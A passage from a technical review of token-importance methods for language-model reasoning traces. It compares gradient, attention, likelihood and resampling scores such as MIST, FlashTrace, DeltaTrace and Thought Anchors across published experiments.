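| Attention rollout | −35.1 (21.4) | −28.8 (22.5) | −4.2 (0.0) | −2.6 (8.0) |
| H2O | −45.2 (22.0) | −32.6 (23.0) | −6.7 (4.7) | −6.6 (10.0) |

The paper's table caption describes the changes as relative, but its text gives the same numbers as percentage points. The Mistral results suggest the changes are relative. Singh and Hakkani-Tür measured the same model's accuracy on GSM8K at 31.5% without fine-tuning, and accuracy cannot drop by 39.5 points from there. This isn't proof, since fine-tuning or a different prompt may have raised the starting accuracy. The unit hardly matters for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, because accuracy starts near 90%, but it matters more on MATH-500. MIST's accuracy there with Llama-3.1-8B was 45.0% at the smallest budget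 and 49.6% at a budget of 80%, so a relative gain of 1.2% would be about 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500.

On GSM8K the differences between the best and worst scores are far too large to be due to chance. MIST's lead over TokenSkip is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues trained only one set of added weights for each combination of score, model and dataset. Chance variation in that one training run could therefore affect the results at all five budgets. The gain on MATH-500 with the smallest model might partly reflect a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which favours shorter output. But TokenSkip shortened the output slightly more and lost accuracy, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

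Attention did worst on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, but this ordering doesn't hold elsewhere. On MATH-500, rollout lost less accuracy than the gradient norm with both models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, rollout lost some accuracy without shortening the output. With Llama-3.1-8B, it shortened the output slightly more than the gradient norm did and still lost less accuracy.

Attention also did better than the gradient norm on multiple-choice questions, though not in every test. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's result changed by +0.2 with H2O, −0.7 with rollout and −1.2 with the gradient norm. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, H2O did better than the gradient norm with one model and worse with the other. MIST did best in all of these tests.

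Two of Zhao and colleagues' baselines differ from the original scores they are named after. Their H2O sums only the attention from the answer, so the original's bias towards early tokens can't explain the baseline's poor results. Their gradient norm comes from Adaptive GoGI-Skip but omits that method's entropy-controlled thresholds. They also computed it just below the top of the network, whereas Zhuang, Wang and Sun had used layer 23 of 34. When Zhao and colleagues restricted MIST to the penultimate layer, it lost up to 4.6 points on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of layer may explain some of the gradient norm's deficit.

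The most relevant comparison for the plain scores is with tokens chosen at random. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on random tokens, but they report those results only in a plot. We therefore can't tell from their table alone whether a score that loses 29% of accuracy is uninformative or favors the wrong tokens.

### Numbers kept and numbers lost

The types of token each score keeps suggest an answer for GSM8K. At a 50% budget with Qwen2.5-1.5B, MIST kept 75% of the numbers in a trace, self-information 33% and rollout 22%, while a random choice would keep half. Self-information is expected to remove numbers more often than chance, because the result of a calculation is often easy to predict, as "84" was. Rollout instead favoured common function words and operators, which Zhao and colleagues suggest often act as hubs for attention.

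MIST also kept 66% of mathematical operators. Its traces therefore contain most of each calculation, while rollout's contain about a fifth of the numbers. On problems that consist of arithmetic, this alone could explain much of the difference in accuracy. A useful control would keep numbers and operators first and fill the rest of the budget with randomly chosen tokens. If it did as well as MIST, the gradients would have added little beyond identifying the type of token. The control needs other text too, because in the experiments by Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, digits alone were almost useless without their original hidden states.

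Singh and Hakkani-Tür found a similar pattern for self-information on traces from another model. Pruning by this score removed mathematical symbols early and kept narration and verbal descriptions of arithmetic for longer. TokenSkip removed pronouns and grammatical words first, and kept symbols at about the same rate as the names of people and objects.

### Students trained on greedily pruned traces

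Singh and Hakkani-Tür also compared scores by training models on pruned traces, but their student models learned from traces written by different teacher models. The teachers were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the students were Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Before training, Llama-2-7B solved 25.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

For each problem, the teacher generated ten traces, and Singh and Hakkani-Tür kept one that reached the correct answer. This gave between 3,800 and 6,714 training examples, depending on the dataset and teacher. They then shortened the same traces to the same number of tokens by greedy pruning, TokenSkip, H2O, self-information or random deletion. Their version of H2O counts attention from all later tokens, as the original does.

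Students trained on greedily pruned traces were the most accurate at every budget on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and MATH. On GSM8K, accuracy fell sharply with self-information and random deletion when little of the trace remained. TokenSkip improved with larger budgets but stayed below greedy pruning. The ordering was the same for both students. The size of each lead is approximate because the results appear in plots rather than tables.

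Greedy pruning and MIST each beat TokenSkip, self-information and H2O in its own paper's experiments. Zhao and colleagues cite greedy pruning but don't include it in their comparison, probably because it takes so many evaluations, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using MIST's two backward passes instead of repeated deletion. Neither group tested a model trained to write long reasoning traces.

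### What student accuracy measures

A trained model can do well for reasons unrelated to what the original answer depended on, so these experiments don't directly test which tokens matter. The clearest evidence is that, in greedy pruning, students trained with the answer-only objective did worse than those trained with the joint objective, which also rewards a predictable trace. The answer-only objective is the more direct measure of answer dependence.

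The egg trace shows why. If we prune it for the answer alone, we can cut it to "84" and the answer stays about as likely. But a student trained on the pruned trace would learn to write 84 straight after the question, without learning to multiply. The joint objective tends to keep "7 × 12 =" because it makes "84" easier to predict, and a student can learn from that step. Student accuracy therefore depends on whether the student can learn to produce the kept text, as well as on whether the answer depends on it.

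A test of which model computes the ranks supports the same conclusion. Singh and Hakkani-Tür replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-2-7B, the student model itself, and the student's accuracy fell by more than it did with the answer-only objective. Accuracy should have risen if the best training text were whatever the student's own predictions depend on.

A score can also fail this test because the sequence of tokens it keeps is hard for a model to learn to write, even if those tokens are important. Pruning by self-information has this problem because it removes predictable words and leaves surprising ones. The large losses on GSM8K may come partly from this and partly from missing numbers.

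The scores also use different information. MIST and the gradient norm use the log-likelihood of the correct answer, and MIST's layer weights use the answer token as well. Plain self-information uses only the question and the earlier trace. The gap between MIST and self-information therefore combines the effect of using gradients with the effect of using the answer. A likelihood score that also used the answer would allow a fairer comparison, but neither group included one.

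Using the answer does not guarantee that a score performs well. Both rollout and Zhao and colleagues' version of H2O start from the answer's positions, yet they lost more than self-information did on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B. TokenSkip's classifier has access to the answer only if the trace states it, yet it beat the gradient norm in every reported comparison.

A more direct test would skip the training, give the original model the kept tokens and measure its answer log-likelihood. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on exact necessity, which beat random and position-based choices at every budget. Running the same test on every score in their table would separate what the answer depends on from what a model can learn.

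### Deletion curves and FlashTrace

Deletion curves, like the perturbation curve used to test AttriCoT, also need no training. They show how the log-probability of a fixed response falls as a researcher masks the highest-ranked tokens in stages.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two measures of this kind to test a method called FlashTrace. The first, RISE, is the area under the curve after rescaling it to 1 for the full text and 0 for the fully masked text, and lower is better. If we mask in four equal stages and the rescaled score goes from 1 to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, the area is 0.2, whereas a steady decline would give 0.5. The second, MAS, adds a penalty for the gap between the response score and the share of total importance held by the unmasked tokens. If the response score has fallen to 0.2 but those tokens still hold 60% of the importance, the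 penalty is 0.4.

FlashTrace is a method for finding the parts of a prompt that led to a response. Pan and colleagues showed why a trace makes this difficult. They gave Qwen3-8B a retrieval task with known key input tokens and scored the tokens with AttnLRP, which passes importance backwards through the network by rules similar to those for gradients. The input received 19% of the importance when the model answered directly, but only 7% when it wrote a trace first. The share of key tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input by importance fell from 26% to 9%.

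This is roughly what we should expect when the trace is held fixed, although Pan and colleagues describe it as a loss of faithfulness. Once the trace contains "84", the answer no longer needs the 7 and the 12 in the question. Those numbers matter because they led the model to write "84", so a method has to explain the trace as well as the answer to give them credit.

FlashTrace scores tokens in repeated steps, or hops. The first hop scores the question and the trace by their contribution to the answer. The second scores earlier tokens by their contribution to the trace tokens, which are weighted by their first-hop scores. If the first hop gives 0.1 of the importance to the question and 0.9 to the trace, and the second gives half of the trace's share to the question, the question's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

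Each hop measures contributions between hidden states. If y is a hidden state and z is the part that came from some token, the contribution of z is

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

which is how much the size of y would shrink without z. The part z includes both the attention weight and the value vector, so the method avoids the main fault of raw attention. It still has no sign, and it measures the effect on a hidden state, not on the probability of the answer.

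FlashTrace handles many target tokens at once by adding up their attention weights before multiplying by the value vector, which they all share. For a 5,000-token response, it took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. On multi-step questions, its RISE was 0.128, fairly close to the 0.116 of a version that traces every reasoning token separately.

### DeltaTrace and finite changes

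In October 2026, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, proposed a gradient-like method that avoids saturation. They run the model twice, once on the original prompt and once with all the prompt tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-sequence token. The response stays the same. They then work backwards through the network as for a gradient, but replace each derivative with the slope between the two runs:

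slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

where a is the input to an operation, h is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the original and masked runs. A derivative describes an infinitely small change, while this slope reproduces the change that masking actually caused.

In the toy model with one copy of "84", removing the number lowers the log-odds z from 4 to −2 and the answer log-likelihood by 2.11 nats. The slope between these points is 2.11 / 6 = 0.35. The number's presence adds 6 to z, so multiplying the slope by 6 gives "84" a score of 2.11, which equals its leave-one-out effect. Gradient times activation gave 0.11.

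When two inputs to a multiplication change together, DeltaTrace divides the interaction equally between them. Each of two interchangeable copies of "84" therefore gets 1.05, and so does each of the digits "8" and "4" when the answer needs both. Integrated gradients gave the same scores, so neither method shows what removing one token would do. But DeltaTrace needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, while integrated gradients may need 50 of each.

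Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with earlier methods on Qwen3-8B, using the examples that Pan and colleagues released. The table gives results for 100 problems from MATH and 95 from MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Information Flow Routes, an earlier method, traces contributions through attention, and FlashTrace builds on it.

| Method | MATH, RISE | MATH, MAS | MoreHopQA, RISE | MoreHopQA, MAS |
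|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking tokens separately | 0.380 | 0.520 | 0.249 | 0.347 |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.524 | 0.286 | 0.458 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace | 0.349 | 0.446 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.232 | 0.332 | 0.070 | 0.155 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The evaluation suits it particularly well, because the deletion curve replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence token and ends at the same fully masked prompt that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which FlashTrace doesn't use. DeltaTrace's large lead on MATH is still good evidence that finite slopes capture something the other methods miss, but a different way of masking would be a fairer test.

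Masking tokens one at a time did badly, even though it measures effects directly. This may be because when a prompt states the same fact twice, masking one mention leaves the other in place, so both would rank low. Pan and colleagues also adapted the older methods to long texts, which may have weakened some of them.

Details of the evaluation can also change how methods rank. In one version of a task where the model must follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text, Pan and colleagues found 70% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth ranked by FlashTrace, compared with 21% for AttnLRP and 14% for Information Flow Routes. Liang and colleagues, who scored only the answer tokens and ranked only tokens in the main passage, found 72% for FlashTrace, 83% for AttnLRP and 81% for Information Flow Routes.

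The main limitation for reasoning traces is that these tests mask the prompt and keep the trace. They show which parts of the question make the whole response likely, and the answer is only a small part of that response. FlashTrace's first hop assigns scores to trace tokens, but the deletion curves don't test those scores. The baselines also don't include plain gradient norm or gradient times activation.

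### The missing token-by-token comparison

No published study seems to have correlated gradient, likelihood and attention scores with exact leave-one-out effects for every token of the same long traces. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) comes closest for one score. It compares integrated gradients with ablation effects at every token in ten responses from each of two models, one of them a DeepSeek-distilled reasoning model. The correlation was lower when all tokens were included, and the researchers suspect this is because most tokens have scores so small that noise dominates. A correlation over a whole trace may therefore be a poor measure of whether a score finds the few tokens with large effects. The overlap among top-ranked tokens would be more informative.

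There is a little more evidence for whole steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* repeated its search for a small sufficient set of steps on MATH-500 with different gradient scores. For one model, the set contained 27.8% of the steps in the sufficient opening stretch with a simple gradient, 29.2% with gradient times input and 26.1% with integrated gradients. These differences are small compared with the variation between problems. But repeated sufficiency tests produced most of the reduction in the number of steps, which would hide differences between the scores.

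An exact comparison is also difficult on long traces, because the trace usually states the answer and the model only has to copy it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), which studies pruning models rather than traces, measured the loss of four models on the answer tokens after the full trace and reported values between 0.00009 and 0.0036 nats. At the lower end, the factor 1 − p that shrinks the gradient is about 200 times smaller than in the toy model. Most leave-one-out effects would be tiny too, and rounding errors could change their order. The effects would be larger if they were measured on the answer's log-odds, or if the trace were cut just before it first states the answer.

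## When the rest of the trace is written anew

Even exact leave-one-out effects for every token would miss the resampling effect, which includes a token's influence on what the model writes next. Measuring the resampling effect takes far more computation than computing any of the scores.

### One fork

Suppose a model working on an algebra problem has written "Let's" and continues with "factor" or "expand", each with probability 0.5. It reaches the right answer in 90% of continuations after "factor" and in 30% after "expand". Before it chooses, its chance of reaching the right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Writing "factor" raises the chance to 0.9, a gain of log(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41 nats. Writing "expand" lowers it to 0.3, a loss of 0.69 nats. Both words have a self-information of 0.69 nats, so we can tell from it that the trace could have gone another way, but not which way was better.

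Deleting "factor" may change nothing once the model has written out the factored working, as with "multiply" in the egg trace. A gradient that accurately estimates this effect will then also be about zero.

The mathematics shows what the gradient leaves out. Let h be the hidden state of the word "factor" and r one way of writing the rest of the trace. The chance of eventually reaching answer a is again an average over every r, and its derivative has two parts:

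∂p(a | h)/∂h = Σᵣ p(a | h, r) · ∂p(r | h)/∂h + Σᵣ p(r | h) · ∂p(a | h, r)/∂h

The first sum covers changes in what the model writes next, and the second covers changes in the answer given what it has written. A gradient score takes only the derivative in the second sum, and only for the one r that the model wrote. The backward pass flows through the hidden states but treats the written tokens as constants, because the software drew each one at random from a list of words, a step that has no derivative. Macar and colleagues name randomness, discreteness and non-differentiability among the reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret. One can estimate the first sum by sampling many continuations, but that takes much more compute, and the main attraction of a gradient score is that it takes little.

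AttriCoT measures how much an earlier step raised the likelihood of each later one. It could therefore detect that "factor" made the factored working more likely, but not that the expanded working would usually have led to a wrong answer.

### The 1 − p limit

A token that the model was almost certain to write can't shift the outcome much compared with what the model would have done anyway. Let p be the token's probability, q the chance of the answer after it, and q′ the average chance after the alternatives. The shift is the difference between q and the model's own average:

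q − [p · q + (1 − p) · q′] = (1 − p)(q − q′)

Since q and q′ both lie between 0 and 1, the shift is at most 1 − p in either direction. This bound corresponds to the upper limit on the answer-conditioned score, but it is in units of probability and also limits how far a token can lower the chance of the answer.

| Token | Probability p | Limit 1 − p | Shift from the model's average | Difference from the alternatives, q − q′ |
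|---|---|---|---|---|
| "factor" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "multiply" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| "84" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| "So" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A large shift therefore requires a surprising token, but a surprising token need not cause one, as "So" shows.

The limit disappears if the experimenter forces a different token. The last column compares "84" only with wrong products, and the difference is 0.86, although the model would have written a wrong product only 2 times in 100. Forced replacement measures how much the token's content matters, whereas ordinary resampling measures how much this draw mattered compared with the model's other likely draws. Resampling is therefore the measure needed to explain why this response came out differently from others. Forced replacement is more useful for finding out what a hidden error would have done, although the model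 might notice a forced error and correct it.

### Thought Anchors

Bogdan and colleagues measured resampling effects for whole sentences. In the original version of *Thought Anchors*, they ran their 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems. They then picked ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

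For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it, and recorded the final answers. They then discarded the continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning to the original. To judge similarity, they used a small model that turns each sentence into a vector, and set the cut-off at the median, so roughly half of all replacements counted as different. The sentence's **counterfactual importance** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

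importance = Σₐ p(a | different sentence) · log [p(a | different sentence) / p(a | original sentence)]

For "factor" in the fork above, with only right and wrong answers, this is 0.3 · log(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 · log(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.03 nats. Without the filter, half the comparison continuations would also begin with "factor", and the score would be only 0.31. The filter works like a forced replacement, except that the alternatives are sampled from the model. The measure has no sign, so a sentence that rescues a solution can score the same as one that ruins it.

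Sentences that state plans or express doubt, including those that backtrack, ranked high under resampling. They also ranked above calculations and recalled facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek. Calculations were the most common type in the original traces, at 33% of sentences, while plans made up 16% and uncertainty 14%.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct final answer falls steadily until sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal first, and then rises sharply. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't show this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

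Planning and backtracking sentences probably rank high because they come where the model has real alternatives. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled such sentences, the replacements differed in meaning more often than replacements for calculations did. A calculation usually carries out a plan the model has already chosen, and if the model doesn't write it now, it often does so a few sentences later. The choice of problems also matters, because no sentence the model is likely to write can have much effect on a problem it always solves. If it solves a problem half the time, some sentences have to separate the successes from the failures.

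The low rank of calculations is harder to interpret. "7 × 12 = 84" and "7 × 12 = 74" are almost the same sentence, and a general-purpose similarity model probably gives them a high similarity score. The filter would then discard the wrong product, leaving the calculation to be compared with some other step. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what a wrong number would have done. The estimates for calculations are also noisier, because fewer of their replacements pass the filter. But noise usually makes a divergence look larger, so it should have raised the scores of calculations and can't easily explain why planning sentences rank higher.

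### How far the three measures agree

The second method in *Thought Anchors* uses attention alone. For each of the model's 1,920 heads, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that every sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate this attention on a few sentences instead of spreading it fairly evenly. The researchers called these **receiver heads** and identified them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. The same heads tended to stand out in both halves of the problem set, with a correlation of 0.67.

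These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to calculations. This only partly matches the resampling results, where self-checking sentences had low counterfactual importance. A sentence's position biases this score as it does the simpler attention scores, although late sentences also gain from being closer to the text that follows them.

To test whether the model needs receiver heads, Bogdan and colleagues switched heads off while it solved 32 problems. Its accuracy was 64% with all heads working. Accuracy fell to 28% with 512 receiver heads off, and to 37% with 512 other heads off, nearly all chosen at random from the same layers. With 256 heads off, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. This is moderate evidence that receiver heads matter for reasoning, but it doesn't establish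 that the sentences they attend to matter.

The third method is the fixed-trace test that served as a baseline for AttriCoT, which blocks attention to whole sentences. To compare this test with resampling, Bogdan and colleagues also used the continuations to estimate how much each sentence raised or lowered the chance that a sentence similar to a given later one would appear. In one trace about page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the chance that a later sentence would propose rechecking every step.

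| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocked attention | 0.19 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

All these comparisons concern a sentence's influence on later sentences, not on the final answer. The correlations are positive in nearly all the traces, so the agreement is real, but a correlation of 0.2 is far too weak for one measure to replace another. Bogdan and colleagues consider the values substantial given the noise in resampling and the differences in what the methods measure. The methods do measure different things, so even a perfect attention score could disagree with resampling. The higher value for nearby sentences fits this explanation, because an indirect effect has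 less text in between to pass through.

Resampling differs more sharply from token deletion. Greedy pruning and MIST mostly keep numbers and symbols, which hold the results that the answer uses, whereas resampling favours sentences that determine what to calculate. A punctuation mark can be a fork when the rest of the trace is resampled, but tokens that only mark a trace's structure do badly in fixed-trace tests, even with their original hidden states. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, keeping only line breaks or only sentence endings gave an area more than 0.7 below that of random tokens on AIME 2025, though there are too few such tokens to fill the larger budgets.

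### Forks at single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such forks token by token. They used GPT-3.5 and 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, they took one response as the base path. At every token in that path, they listed up to ten alternatives that the model gave a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answers.

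This gives a distribution over final answers at every position, weighting each alternative by its probability. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in this distribution. For one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely until token 34. The language model then wrote the wrong actress's name, and nearly all continuations ended at that wrong answer.

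They also examined alternative tokens that would have changed the outcome had the model drawn them. Their survival measure is the chance of never drawing such a token when redrawing at every position of the base path. They counted an alternative as changing the outcome if it moved the answer distribution by more than 0.6, which means a shift of at least 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers.

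| Task | Responses with an abrupt change (%) | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0 | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63 | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30 | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 27 | 0.18 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 43 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 32 | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (ending a story) | 7 | 0.27 |

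Bigelow and colleagues conclude that language models are often a single token away from a very different answer. The survival figures support this less strongly than it seems. If each of 100 tokens carries a 2% risk, survival is 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13, even though no single position is a major fork. This may be why CoinFlip has low survival without a single abrupt change. The measure also returns to the base path after every harmless draw, so a survival of 0.2 doesn't mean that 80% of new responses would end at a different answer.

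Some forks came at unexpected tokens. In a GSM8K problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Digits can also be forks if the model is uncertain about them. In a physics question, the first digit of the result had a 54% probability of being 9 and a 29% probability of being 8, and the choice determined the answer. This fits the 1 − p limit, which is 0.46 for the 9 but 0.02 for the "84" in the egg trace.

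### Noise and cost

Resampling estimates are noisy. If the true chance of an answer is 0.5, an estimate from 100 continuations has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.07. A shift of 0.3, as at "factor", is much larger than this, but a shift of 0.05 could easily be noise. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

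In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, generating 1.77 billion tokens. The error was almost exactly proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples. With 1,000 continuations at every token, the answer distribution was smooth almost everywhere and changed sharply only at a few forks. Many of the smaller jumps in a curve estimated from 20 or 30 continuations per token are therefore sampling noise, not signs that the model is sensitive to every word.

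Because the distribution changes little across most positions, estimates can pool neighbouring positions. The method in *Forking Fast* first looks for abrupt changes, then averages only the positions between them. With 30 continuations per sentence, smoothing made the estimates for the reasoning model about as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 3.1 times as many continuations. With 100, smoothing barely improved accuracy, and at the largest forks the smoothed estimates were slightly less accurate than the raw ones.

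Skipping positions saves compute but can miss the forks. With Llama and 30 continuations per position, the average error near forks after smoothing was 0.07 when the researchers resampled at every fourth token, 0.09 at every eighth and 0.16 at every sixteenth. Wider gaps than that barely increased the error, because resampling at every sixteenth token already missed the fork.

The original *Forking Paths* analysis needed about a million tokens per response. A long reasoning trace requires even more. *Thought Anchors* uses roughly 14,000 continuations for an average trace, each about half as long as the trace, for a total of around 30 million tokens. Resampling at every token would take around 30 times as many.

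### Which tokens to train on

Entropy takes almost no extra compute and identifies the positions where forks are possible. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose which tokens to train on in reinforcement learning. Of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems, more than half had entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" had high entropy, while word endings and parts of mathematical expressions had low entropy.

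Wang and colleagues trained three models with a standard method and again with a version that updated the weights using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem:

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Average response length, all tokens | Average response length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
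| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% gave much worse results. This is good evidence that the top fifth is enough to train on for these models. The evidence beyond Qwen is weaker, since the one Llama model tested did poorly on AIME with either method. The comparison of different shares also has no run with a random fifth of the tokens, so it doesn't show how much of the larger models' gain comes from choosing tokens by entropy and how much from updating on fewer tokens.

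A token's usefulness for training is separate from both its fixed-trace effect and its resampling effect. As the low GMTS score of "84" illustrated, a model gains little from training on a token it is already almost certain to write. Leaving that token out of the update therefore loses little, but the model still writes it and uses it to answer.

A test without training gives more direct evidence about forks. Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, separately for tokens with entropy above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature for high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it for the rest. Raising the temperature for low-entropy tokens did far more harm than raising it for high-entropy ones, and could produce nonsense. So the correct answer does depend on low-entropy tokens, but the model already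 gets them right.

### When the answer is settled

A fork can't affect the answer if the model has already settled on one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where three models settled on an answer, using two mathematics benchmarks, logic puzzles and science questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They kept only traces that raised the model's confidence in its answer by at least 0.5.

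Confidence usually jumped in one step. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the **commitment boundary**. Depending on the benchmark, the boundary came on average after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens for the Gemma 4 model they tested, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The text after the boundary often contained further checks and expressions of doubt, but these rarely changed the forced answer.

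As a second test, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered up to the boundary (%) | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after the boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. When Scalena and colleagues altered the earlier part, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might repeat the correct numbers. When they altered the later part, they left the whole earlier derivation intact. A fairer test would alter the earlier numbers and keep the rest. Altering half of the later numbers also still changed 28% of the answers, so it goes too far to say the later text has little or no influence on the answer.

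Scalena and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise the boundary from the model's hidden states and stopped the reasoning there. On MATH-500, stopping at the first sentence the classifier marked as final used 39% fewer tokens and kept 89% of the full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row used 26% fewer tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. This did better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, so the hidden states contain information about when a particular trace can stop.

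The boundary marks where the model would give its final answer if forced to stop, but its eventual answer may not be certain at that point. In the base-16 problem, the model first derived the correct answer, 19, in sentence 41. It then identified the conflict with its earlier answer, 20, and alternated between the two. If forced to answer at sentence 41, it would probably have said 19, but resampled continuations settled permanently on 19 only after sentence 73, and before then some could still end with a different answer.
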